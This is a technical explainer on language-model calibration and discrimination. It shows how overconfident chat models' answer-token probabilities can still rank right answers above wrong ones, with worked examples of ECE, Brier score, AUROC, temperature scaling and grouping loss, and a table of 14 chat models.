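# Whether overconfident language models' token probabilities still carry usable uncertainty

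## Token probabilities, calibration and discrimination

A large language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word, part of a word or a letter label. At each step it computes a probability for every token it could write next, so each answer has a probability, which is the probability of the tokens that make it up. Engineers would like to use this as the probability that the answer is right, for instance to pass doubtful answers to a person, but in most chat models it is far higher than the actual chance of being right.

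An overconfident model's token probabilities may still be useful. Suppose a model answers a hundred questions, fifty of them correctly, and gives a probability of 0.9 to every right answer and 0.8 to every wrong one. The model is miscalibrated, because answers at 0.8 should be right four times in five and here they are never right. But its probabilities separate right from wrong perfectly, so a program that discards every answer below 0.85 keeps all fifty right answers and none of the wrong ones. How closely real overconfident models resemble this one has to be measured, and it varies a good deal from case to case.

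### From logits to the probability of an answer

The last layer of a model produces a raw score, or logit, for each token. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities that sum to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If the labels A, B and C in a multiple-choice question have logits of 5, 3 and 1, and other tokens are negligible, softmax gives them probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. Software usually reports the logarithms of these probabilities, called log-probabilities, which are zero at certainty and negative otherwise. Since $\log p_i = z_i - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$, and the last term is the same for every token, the gap between two log-probabilities equals the gap between the two logits. The gap between the top two candidates is called the margin. Here it is 2, so A is about $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as probable as B.

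Doubling all three logits keeps A first but raises its probability to 0.982. Because scaling the logits changes the confidence and not the choice, dividing every logit by one number (temperature scaling) can sometimes undo overconfidence.

With letter labels, one can compare candidates in one step by reading the probabilities of A, B, C and so on at the answer position. Some probability usually goes to tokens that are not labels, such as the "The" of a full sentence. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, therefore divide each label's probability by the total for all the permitted labels. If A has 0.6, B has 0.2 and other tokens have the remaining 0.2, A's normalized score is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. Across the models and tasks they tried, this normalized score separated right answers from wrong ones better than the raw probability did.

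Longer answers need a rule for combining tokens. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a question $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its $T$ tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it, so its log-probability is a sum:

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Every extra token makes the sum of log-probabilities more negative, which counts against long answers. The common remedy is to divide the sum by the number of tokens, $T$, but the sum and the average can rank answers differently. For example, a one-token answer with probability 0.4 has a log-probability of −0.92, while an answer of four tokens at 0.75 each has a sum of −1.15 and an average of −0.29. The four-token answer therefore ranks lower by the sum but higher by the average.

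Neither summing nor averaging is right in general. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, tested both on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Averaging raised accuracy from 57.6% to 77.2% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a passage, but lowered it from 73.5% to 67.0% on a set of easy school science questions. Length can also distort the score as a measure of confidence. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, averaged over tokens because harder programming problems need longer solutions, so a summed score would partly measure length.

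Another problem is that different wordings of the same answer split its probability. Holtzman and colleagues asked GPT-3 for the most populous nation in North America. Given the options "USA" and "Canada", it assigns the higher probability to "USA", but when "USA" is replaced with "U.S. of A.", "Canada" wins, because hardly anybody writes "U.S. of A.". *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) points out that the split cannot change which option comes first as long as the total probability of all unlisted strings is smaller than the gap between the top two options. If "USA" has probability 0.55, "Canada" has 0.2 and everything else shares the remaining 0.25, the split cannot change the model's choice, but 0.55 still understates its total probability for that country. More generally, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) argue in *Teaching models to express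 their uncertainty in words* that log-probabilities describe uncertainty over ways of expressing a claim rather than over the claim itself. Labelling the options with letters avoids most of this problem, which is one reason so much of the evidence comes from multiple-choice tests.

### Calibration and discrimination on six answers

A model is calibrated if, for every value of $p$, a fraction $p$ of the answers to which it gives confidence $p$ are right. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, so it can't be checked on a single one. Discrimination is how well the scores rank right answers above wrong ones, regardless of the scores' absolute values. The table uses six invented answers to show how the standard measures work. The third column gives the model's own probabilities, the fourth replaces them with hand-picked lower numbers that keep the same order, and the last gives every answer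 0.5.

| Answer | Outcome | Model's probability | Same order, lower numbers | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 2 | right | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 3 | wrong | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 4 | right | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | wrong | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| 6 | wrong | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| **Overconfidence** | | 0.383 | 0 | 0 |
| **ECE** | | 0.383 | 0.067 | 0 |
| **Brier score** | | 0.337 | 0.114 | 0.250 |
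| **AUROC** | | 0.889 | 0.889 | 0.500 |

Overconfidence is mean confidence minus accuracy, when the difference is positive. The model's six probabilities average 0.883 and half its answers are right, so it is overconfident by 0.383.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighting each group by its size:

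$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m\bigr|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in group $m$ and $N$ is the total. If the four highest scores form one group and the two lowest form another, the top group has a mean confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.75, a gap of 0.20. The bottom group has a mean confidence of 0.75 and an accuracy of 0, a gap of 0.75. The weighted average of the gaps is 0.383, which equals the overconfidence because confidence exceeds accuracy in both groups. In the fourth column, the top group is slightly underconfident and the bottom group is overconfident. These gaps cancel in the overconfidence figure, which is zero, but both add to the ECE.

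ECE depends on how the answers are grouped. With one answer per group, the model's ECE would be 0.43. Researchers also differ on whether to count only the chosen answer or every option, so ECE values from different papers are seldom comparable to two decimal places.

The Brier score needs no groups. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

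$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - o_i)^2$$

The three confident errors account for almost all of the model's Brier score of 0.337. Giving every answer a probability of 0.5 always scores 0.25, so a reader who took the model's probabilities literally would do worse than one who ignored them. The same is true of the model that gives 0.9 to right answers and 0.8 to wrong ones, which has a Brier score of 0.325 even though it ranks the answers perfectly.

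AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Three right and three wrong answers make nine pairs. The right answer scores higher in every pair except one, where answer 4 is right but scores below answer 3, so the AUROC is 8/9. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average. Lowering the confidence values without changing their order cuts the Brier score by two thirds but doesn't change the AUROC. The ordering is useful even with the original values. Declining to answer whenever confidence is below 0.9 leaves four answers, three of them right, which raises accuracy from 50% to 75%.

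The last column shows why ECE alone is not enough. A constant score equal to average accuracy has an ECE of zero but doesn't separate correct answers from wrong ones. The table is invented, but the problem also occurs in practice. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) examined RLCR, a training method in which the model writes out its confidence. On every model in the comparison, RLCR lowered both average ECE and AUROC, as its scores drifted towards a near-constant value.

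### What post-training did to calibration

Most later work starts from a study by Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic. They tested pretrained models, which have learned only to predict text, with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. The tests included BIG Bench, a large collection of varied tasks, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. When the question listed lettered options and the model only had to give the letter, the largest models were well calibrated, even on questions written to trip models up. Calibration improved with model size and with a few worked examples in the prompt. It was worse when the model had to write out the option in full, and much worse when "none of the above" replaced one of the options.

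The same paper describes a quick experiment on a model after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is post-training that rewards the answers people prefer. The model's probabilities looked very badly calibrated. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 2.5 on all three test sets largely fixed the problem. The paper warns that more intensive reinforcement learning might damage calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature could not repair.

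A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed the effect in a frontier model. Two plots compare the model's confidence with its accuracy on a subset of MMLU, using the probabilities of the letters A to D. The pretrained model's confidence closely matches its accuracy, and OpenAI calls it "highly calibrated". The match is worse after post-training, which OpenAI writes "hurts calibration significantly". The two versions were about equally accurate on average on multiple-choice exams, so a change in ability does not explain the difference in calibration.

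The pattern has held in newer models. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared the pretrained and chat versions of six open-weight models on MMLU, using the probabilities of all four answer options.

| Model | Accuracy, pretrained | Accuracy, chat | ECE, pretrained | ECE, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.167 |
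| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.245 |

Every model became more accurate and worse calibrated. ECE rose by 0.158 on average, with 0.131 due to post-training itself and the rest due to the chat format of the prompt. The rise ranged from about 0.05 in the larger Llama to 0.36 in the smaller Gemma, so knowing only that a model was post-trained gives little indication of how miscalibrated it will be.

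None of these figures shows whether the ordering survived. Xie and colleagues measured both calibration and discrimination in five post-trained models on seven benchmarks. Average ECE ranged from 0.11 to 0.26, while average AUROC stayed between 0.75 and 0.81. On HellaSwag, the worse-calibrated of two models had slightly better discrimination: GLM-4 had an ECE of 0.016 and an AUROC of 0.827, while the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 had an ECE six times as high and an AUROC of 0.857. This is decent evidence that an overconfident model's token probabilities can still rank its answers usefully.

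Other results are weaker. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) used the entropy of the token probabilities, which measures how widely the model spreads them, as its score on 790 questions. The score's AUROC was 0.599, not far above chance. Fitting a logistic curve to the scores reduced ECE from 0.182 to 0.021, but reduced the Brier score only from 0.285 to 0.247, slightly better than the 0.25 from always predicting 0.5. The paper concludes that RLHF destroys calibration but preserves the ordering, yet these results show little ordering, either because RLHF removed it or because there was little to begin with.

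Calibration evidence is hard to get for the newest commercial models. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) found no calibration results in the public reports on nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Outsiders often cannot measure calibration themselves because they cannot see the token probabilities. According to Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Anthropic's Claude models have never returned log-probabilities and Google's Gemini stopped returning them at version 3.1 Pro, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 still supplied them. OpenAI has withdrawn them from its interfaces for reasoning models (*Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents*, 2026), and requesting them from its Astra model returns an error (*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, 2026).

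### Three sources of confidence

Where log-probabilities are missing, developers use other measures, and "confidence" then refers to different quantities. Answer-token probability, the measure discussed so far, is computed as the model generates each answer. A variant asks the model whether a proposed answer is true and reads the probability of the token for "True" or "Yes". Xie and colleagues used it for three of their seven benchmarks, where answers were too varied to compare directly. This variant is biased toward answers presented as the model's own. In experiments by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, models gave the same answer a probability 16 percentage points higher on average when the prompt presented it as the model's own than when it presented it as the user's.

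Stated confidence is a percentage that the model writes out when asked how sure it is. It works with any model and any question, but it also tends to exceed accuracy. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models on several sets of questions and found an average stated confidence of 88% against an accuracy of 79%. Overconfidence was greatest on hard questions, and most models were underconfident on easy ones. Overconfidence persists in newer models, though its degree varies. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol states about 98% confidence and is right about 82% of the time, whereas Anthropic's Fable 5 is close to calibrated when irrelevant material does not bury the evidence. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) shows a similar spread, with an ECE of 0.069 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.344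 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

Measuring agreement across samples takes more computation, because the user must put the same question to the model many times and find the share of replies that match the most common one. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, drew 50 replies per question and grouped them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. In more than 650 experiments, pretrained models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated by this measure, while chat models were often overconfident. Post-training affects this measure too, since the replies are sampled from the same sharpened probabilities.

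No source of confidence estimates is best in every test. Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to state its confidence on arithmetic and compared the result with its answer-token probabilities. On questions with several correct answers, such as naming any prime below 208, stated confidence had the better (lower) Brier score, 0.220 against 0.374, as expected when probability is split among the correct answers. On multiplication and division, which have only one correct answer, token probabilities scored better, 0.104 against 0.155. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found GPT-4's stated probabilities substantially better calibrated than its token probabilities. Hsiao found a similar result for recent GPT models judging other models' text, but only with a prompt that warned against overconfidence and made the model argue both sides. That study measured agreement with human raters, on matters of taste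 as well as fact. A result about one source therefore cannot be assumed to hold for another, even in the same model.

### Two questions for an overconfident model

An overconfident model's scores may still rank right answers above wrong ones, but the ranking can be too weak to use. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra on 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. Its probabilities of success were far too high, but they ranked the problems it went on to resolve above the others with an AUROC of 0.714.

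In a simulation in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), a model that is wrong 25% of the time can cut its error rate to 5% by declining to answer some questions, but at an AUROC of 0.71 it also discards 52% of its correct answers. At 0.85, roughly the top of the range that the paper found in the literature on factual questions, it still discards about 28% of them, and this loss falls below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or higher. Losing half the correct answers may be well worthwhile if a stronger model or a person handles the declined questions, but less so if the user gets no reply.

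## What rescaling an overconfident score can and cannot restore

One formula can correct an overconfident model's scores if training distorted them in the same way for every question. When the distortion differs from question to question, the score alone is usually not enough to recover the true probabilities.

### A stretch shared by every question

Distortions are easiest to describe in log-odds. The log-odds of a probability $p$ are $\ln(p/(1-p))$, so 50% has log-odds of 0, 70% has 0.85 and 99.99% has 9.2. When a model chooses between two candidates, the log-odds of its choice equal the margin.

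Suppose a model's log-odds are always five times the true log-odds. An answer with a 70% chance of being right has true log-odds of 0.847, which the model inflates to 4.24, a probability of 98.6%. For an answer with a 60% chance, the log-odds go from 0.405 to 2.03, a probability of 88.4%. Both probabilities are far too high, but the answer more likely to be right still has the higher one, and dividing the model's log-odds by five recovers exactly 70% and 60%.

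AUROC depends only on comparisons between scores. Applying a strictly increasing function $g$ to every score leaves AUROC unchanged, because $g(a) > g(b)$ exactly when $a > b$. Multiplying the log-odds by 50 instead of 5 would make the model far more overconfident but wouldn't change its AUROC. For abstention, Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026) prove in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* that any threshold on the rescaled score accepts the same answers as some threshold on the original.

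*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo et al., 2017) proposed temperature scaling to correct miscalibration. The user chooses the temperature $T$ that gives the correct answers in a set of labelled examples the highest probability. In the example, $T = 5$ is exactly right. A roughly constant stretch like the one in the example would explain why a single temperature largely corrected the calibration of Kadavath and colleagues' post-trained model on every test set.

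### A stretch that differs by question

Suppose the model multiplies the true log-odds of being right by 10 on one kind of question and by 3 on another. An answer of the first kind with a 60% chance of being right then gets a score of 98.3%, while an answer of the second kind with a 70% chance gets only 92.7%, so the answer less likely to be right has the higher score. With a hundred answers of each kind, ranking by the true chances would give an AUROC of 0.555, while ranking by the reported scores would give 0.445, which is worse than random.

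No increasing function can correct the order of these two answers. A function that turned 98.3% into 60% and 92.7% into 70% would correct this pair but fail on others. When the model reports 92.7%, the true chance is 56% on a question of the first kind and 70% on one of the second, but a function can return only one value for that score. If the two kinds are equally common at that score, the best value is 63%, which is correct on average but wrong for both.

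Grouping loss is the error that comes from giving the same score to cases with different chances of being correct. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, prove that a reversible recalibration leaves grouping loss unchanged. A recalibration that merges scores with different true accuracies increases it.

Reducing grouping loss requires information that the score does not contain. If the multiplier were 10 for law questions and 3 for chemistry questions, using a separate temperature for each subject would restore every probability. No choice of temperatures could do this if the multiplier varied with something nobody had recorded.

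### Boosts and noise

A model's confidence can also rise by an amount unrelated to whether the answer is right. Adding the same amount to every answer's log-odds doesn't change how the answers rank. Adding 3, for example, turns 70% into 97.9%, 60% into 96.8% and 10% into 69.1%, and subtracting 3 restores the original values. Dividing the log-odds by a temperature can't restore them, because the third answer's log-odds are now positive and would stay positive, which keeps its probability above 50%. Platt scaling can, because it fits a constant as well as a multiplier.

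A confidence boost lowers discrimination when it applies to only some answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, for example, found extra confidence in answers presented as the model's own. A uniform boost of this kind would not change the ranking within a set of only the model's own answers, but in a set that also included users' answers, it would rank some of the model's wrong answers above users' right ones.

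Random noise, which adds a different amount to each answer, lowers discrimination whenever the original scores carried information. The size of the loss depends on how large the noise is compared with the differences between scores. Suppose the log-odds of right and wrong answers both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and right answers average 1.5 higher. If the noise is independent and has a standard deviation of $\tau$, then

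$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{1.5}{\sqrt{2(1+\tau^2)}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Without noise the AUROC is 0.856. It falls to 0.773 at $\tau = 1$ and to 0.631 at $\tau = 3$.

Stretching the log-odds makes the ranking less vulnerable to noise added afterward. If training multiplies all the log-odds by five and then adds noise with a standard deviation of 1, the noise is a fifth as large as the new spread, and the AUROC falls from 0.856 to 0.851. An extremely overconfident model can therefore keep its ranking almost intact, while a mildly overconfident one can lose most of its ranking to noise.

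### Temperature scaling with more than two candidates

When there are two candidates with a margin of $m$, temperature scaling gives the first a probability of $1/(1+e^{-m/T})$. This rises with $m$ at every temperature, so temperature scaling can't change the order of the questions. With more candidates, the top probability depends on all the gaps. If $z_{(1)}$ is the highest logit, then

$$p_{\mathrm{top}}(T) = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{j \neq (1)} e^{-(z_{(1)}-z_j)/T}}$$

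A change of temperature changes how much each gap counts, so two questions can swap places.

| Logits | Margin | Top probability, T = 1 | Top probability, T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 0, −10, −10 | 3 | 0.953 | 0.645 |
| 4.5, 0, 0, 0 | 4.5 | 0.968 | 0.507 |

In the first row, the top candidate has one serious alternative and two distant ones. In the second row, it has three weak alternatives, each about 1% as probable as the top candidate at $T = 1$. Raising the temperature to 4 makes each of those three 32% as probable as the top candidate, but brings the two distant alternatives in the first row to only 4%. The order of the two questions by confidence reverses at a temperature of about 1.37 and stays reversed at every higher temperature.

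At very low temperatures, the top probability ranks questions by the gap between the two highest logits, because the other logits have almost no effect. At very high temperatures, it ranks them by how far the top logit is above the average of all the logits. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives an example with three images and four classes in which temperatures of 0.3, 1 and 3 rank the images in three different orders.

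How often this matters has to be measured by experiment, and most of the experiments come from selective classification, the study of classifiers that can decline to answer. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) tested image classifiers and Gemma 3 4B, one of Google's small language models. Temperature scaling lowered ECE but hardly changed how well the score worked for choosing which answers to decline. They also argue that swaps are very rare because the two questions' top probabilities are equal only at isolated temperatures, but this argument is weak because a pair can stay swapped at every temperature beyond the crossing, as the pair in the table does.

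Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, found much larger effects in some models. They tested 84 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They plotted the error rate against the share of images accepted and normalized the area under the curve so that 0 means a perfect ordering and 1 a random one. The table gives their results for a classifier known for its poor ranking and for an older, less accurate one.

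| Score | EfficientNet-V2-XL | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Top probability, T = 1 | 0.440 | 0.184 |
| Top probability, T fitted for calibration | 0.351 | 0.185 |
| Top probability, T chosen for ranking | 0.196 | 0.184 |
| Margin between the top two logits | 0.194 | 0.205 |

Choosing the temperature to optimize ranking removed more than half of EfficientNet's excess error but did not help VGG16. A temperature fitted for calibration achieved only part of that gain. The margin, whose ranking does not depend on temperature, did as well as the best temperature on EfficientNet but slightly worse than the plain top probability on VGG16.

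The gains would probably be smaller for an overconfident chat model. Cattelan and Silva found that the classifiers with the most to gain tended to be underconfident, putting too much probability on unlikely classes, and that very confident ones tended to rank their answers well already. A multiple-choice question with four options also has only two options besides the top two that could disturb that ranking, compared with 998 in ImageNet.

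Even so, the effect complicates comparisons between scores. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) points out that a researcher can make a probability-based score look better or worse by changing the scale of the logits, without changing any answers, and that there is no standard scale. To get calibrated probabilities without reordering questions, a user can apply an increasing function to the top probability at $T = 1$ instead of to the logits. An interface that returns only the few most likely tokens can also reorder questions, because it leaves terms out of the sum.

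The other logits can also help when the stretch differs by question. Cattelan and Silva centred each image's logits on their average, divided them by a measure of their size and used the largest result as the score. Used with softmax, this amounts to giving each image its own temperature. This method lowered EfficientNet's figure from 0.440 to 0.169. Before tuning, no threshold could bring the classifier's error rate down to 2%, but afterwards it could reach 2% while answering on 55% of the images. On VGG16, however, the same method raised the figure from 0.184 to 0.202, so anyone using it needs labelled examples to check that it helps.

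### Rounding and ties

An overconfident model's scores crowd together near 1, which is called saturation. For example, probabilities of 0.9999 and 0.99999 have log-odds of 9.2 and 11.5. If the model had stretched its log-odds by a factor of five, the true chances would be 86% and 91%. Rounding the scores to two decimal places turns both into 1.00, and rescaling can't recover the difference.

Log-probabilities preserve the difference between answers with probabilities of 0.9999 and 0.99999, provided that the software stores enough digits. The two log-probabilities are about −0.0001 and −0.00001, which both round to zero at three decimals. The runner-up's log-probability is safer to store. With two candidates, it is −9.21 for the first answer and −11.51 for the second, and subtracting it from the leader's log-probability gives the margin.

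Rounding scores for display does no lasting harm if the original numbers are kept. True ties arise when the number format has too few digits to tell two scores apart. In the common 32-bit format, the largest number below 1 is about $1 - 6 \times 10^{-8}$, so a probability within about $3 \times 10^{-8}$ of 1 becomes exactly 1. The margin between the top two logits survives, since a number such as 17 or 20 is easy to store. The 16-bit format bfloat16, which many language models use, is much coarser. Probabilities above about 0.998 become 1, and logits between 16 and 32 can only be multiples of 0.125. If two predictions have top logits of 20.03 and 20.05, both become 20, and if the runner-up has a logit of 18 in each case, the margins are equal too, so taking logarithms afterwards can't separate the two predictions.

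When rounding gives a right and a wrong answer the same score, AUROC counts the pair as half correct. Suppose a fraction $t$ of such right-wrong pairs become tied, and the unrounded score had ordered a fraction $a$ of the tied pairs correctly. AUROC then falls by $t(a - 0.5)$. If half the pairs tie and the unrounded score had ordered 75% of them correctly, AUROC falls by 0.125. Ties also limit abstention, because a threshold must accept all the answers with the same score or none. Rabanser and Papernot recommend higher numerical precision, or adding a tiny random number to each score. The random number lets a program accept some of the tied answers, but it can't recover their original order.

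### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score divides into a part that recalibration can remove and a part that it can't. To derive the split, group the $N$ answers by score. Let $n_k$ answers have the score $s_k$, and let $f_k$ be the fraction of them that are right. For an answer $i$ in group $k$ with outcome $o_i$,

$$(s_k-o_i)^2 = (s_k-f_k)^2 + 2(s_k-f_k)(f_k-o_i) + (f_k-o_i)^2$$

When we add this up over the group, the middle term vanishes because the outcomes average $f_k$. The last term averages $f_k(1-f_k)$, because a fraction $f_k$ of the outcomes are 1 and the rest are 0. Over all groups,

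$$\mathrm{Brier} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (s_k-f_k)^2}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k f_k(1-f_k)}_{\text{refinement}}$$

The calibration part is zero when each score equals the fraction of answers with that score that are right. The refinement part depends only on which answers share a score, not on the score's value. It is small when the answers in each group are nearly all right or nearly all wrong.

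If $f$ is the overall accuracy, we can write refinement as

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k f_k(1-f_k) = f(1-f) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (f_k-f)^2$$

The first term on the right is the Brier score of a constant forecast equal to the overall accuracy. The second, called resolution, is how much sorting the answers improves on that forecast. Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, introduced this three-term version for weather forecasts. DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, showed that a similar split exists for every strictly proper scoring rule, meaning one under which forecasters get the best expected score only by reporting their true beliefs. They also showed that replacing each forecast with its observed frequency removes the calibration part and leaves the refinement part unchanged.

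The table applies the split to 100 answers that each have a 60% chance of being right and 100 that each have a 70% chance, assuming that exactly 60 in the first group and 70 in the second are right.

| Score for the 60% and 70% answers | Calibration | Refinement | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True chances: 60%, 70% | 0 | 0.2250 | 0.2250 | 0.555 |
| Log-odds times 5: 88.4%, 98.6% | 0.0811 | 0.2250 | 0.3061 | 0.555 |
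| Log-odds times 10 and 3: 98.3%, 92.7% | 0.0991 | 0.2250 | 0.3241 | 0.445 |
| Constant: 65%, 65% | 0 | 0.2275 | 0.2275 | 0.500 |

Dividing the log-odds by five turns the second row into the first and removes the whole calibration part. In the third row the order is reversed, but refinement is still 0.2250 because the two groups still have different scores. A function that maps 98.3% to a lower value than 92.7% could restore both chances here, but only because no other questions share those scores. A function that never decreases can do no better than giving both groups 65%, the constant score in the last row.

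Even forecasting the true chances beats the constant forecast by only 0.0025, because 60% and 70% are close together. Similarly, the recalibration in *The Alignment Tax* removed most of the calibration error but hardly beat a constant forecast, because the scores did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. By contrast, the Brier score of the model that gives 0.9 to every right answer and 0.8 to every wrong one consists entirely of calibration error, so recalibration would bring it to zero.

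The formula needs several answers at each score. If every score is different, each group contains one answer, so $f_k$ is 0 or 1 and the whole Brier score counts as calibration error. *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* (2026), a study of whether models can tell which questions are answerable, uses a common workaround. It fits the increasing step function that best matches the outcomes (isotonic regression) and counts the resulting fall in the Brier score as calibration error. For the six invented answers in the first section, the fitted values are 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, from the highest score to the lowest. The Brier score falls from 0.337 to 0.083, so the estimated calibration error is 0.254. This estimate is optimistic because the function was fitted to the same six answers it is judged on.

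ECE does not measure refinement, so it can be better for a useless score than for a perfect one. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the true chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 10,000 cases and a separate group for each score, a forecaster who reports every true chance has an expected ECE of about 0.33, while one who always reports 0.5 has about 0.003. Using fewer groups narrows the difference but does not remove it. The Brier score ranks the two forecasters correctly, with about 0.167 for the true chances and 0.25 for the constant. Foster and Hart (2022) argue more generally that a forecaster can always make the calibration part as small as they like, so a small value is no evidence of expertise.

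### The best that recalibration can do

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado split refinement into grouping loss and the uncertainty that would remain even if the score used everything known about the question. In their example, half the cases have a 90% chance and half have a 10% chance, but the score is always 50%. This score is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score of 0.25 consists of 0.16 from grouping loss and 0.09 from remaining uncertainty. In their simulations, recalibration removed nearly all the calibration error and left grouping loss essentially unchanged. Grouping loss was lower for a score based on more information and higher for a coarsely rounded score.

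The best possible recalibration replaces each score with the true fraction of right answers at that score. The Brier score then equals its refinement part, and no other function of the score can make it lower. In practice, users have to estimate those fractions from a limited number of labelled answers, and recalibrating with the estimates can make the scores worse. On a German credit-risk data set, Charpentier and Fernandes Machado found that recalibration improved a logistic regression but raised the logarithmic loss of a random forest from 0.52 to 0.63.

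Strictly increasing recalibration doesn't change which answers a user would keep at a given rate of abstention, but it does help the user choose a threshold for answering. Suppose a wrong answer loses four times as much as a right answer gains. Answering is then worthwhile only above an 80% chance of being right. If the log-odds of the model's raw score are five times the true log-odds, a user who applies the 80% threshold to the raw score will accept answers with a true chance as low as 57%. The correct threshold on the raw score is 99.9%, and recalibration is one way to find it.

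Keeping a better set of answers at the same rate of abstention requires a score built from something other than the top probability, such as the remaining logits, the subject of the question or the output of other models. In Rabanser and Papernot's test on Gemma 3 4B, combining five fine-tuned copies of the model improved both calibration and ranking, whereas temperature scaling improved only calibration.

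## Fourteen chat models on multiple-choice questions

Recalibration does little to improve the ranking of a model's answers, so the usefulness of an overconfident model's probabilities depends on how good that ranking already is. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, measured the ranking in 14 chat models on about 600,000 prompts. Most of the models were clearly overconfident and none ranked its answers perfectly, but the most accurate ones ranked them well. The invented model that gives 0.9 to right answers and 0.8 to wrong ones also comes from their paper.

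### Letter probabilities as a score

The questions came from HellaSwag, MMLU, ARC-Challenge (school science), TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular misconceptions) and WinoGrande (sentences in which the model must work out who did what). Plaut and colleagues took up to 6,000 questions from each dataset, 21,407 in all, and asked every model each question in two phrasings. The prompt asked for only the letter of the answer. A program then found the letter in the reply and recorded the probability the model had given it among all possible tokens, not just the permitted letters. Each figure in the table averages ten results, one for each dataset and phrasing. The last column uses the letter's logit as the score, but OpenAI's interface did not supply logits.

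| Model | Accuracy | AUROC, probability | AUROC, raw logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6% | 0.855 | – |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | 0.817 | 0.726 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69.0% | 0.616 | 0.624 |
| Yi 34B | 69.0% | 0.675 | 0.664 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.3% | 0.757 | – |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 67.2% | 0.599 | 0.652 |
| Llama 3 8B | 58.6% | 0.712 | 0.689 |
| Llama 2 70B | 58.3% | 0.694 | 0.633 |
| Mistral 7B | 56.9% | 0.635 | 0.627 |
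| Yi 6B | 52.1% | 0.668 | 0.617 |
| Llama 2 13B | 46.7% | 0.601 | 0.580 |
| Falcon 40B | 44.2% | 0.596 | 0.551 |
| Llama 2 7B | 40.6% | 0.573 | 0.559 |
| Falcon 7B | 29.1% | 0.518 | 0.517 |

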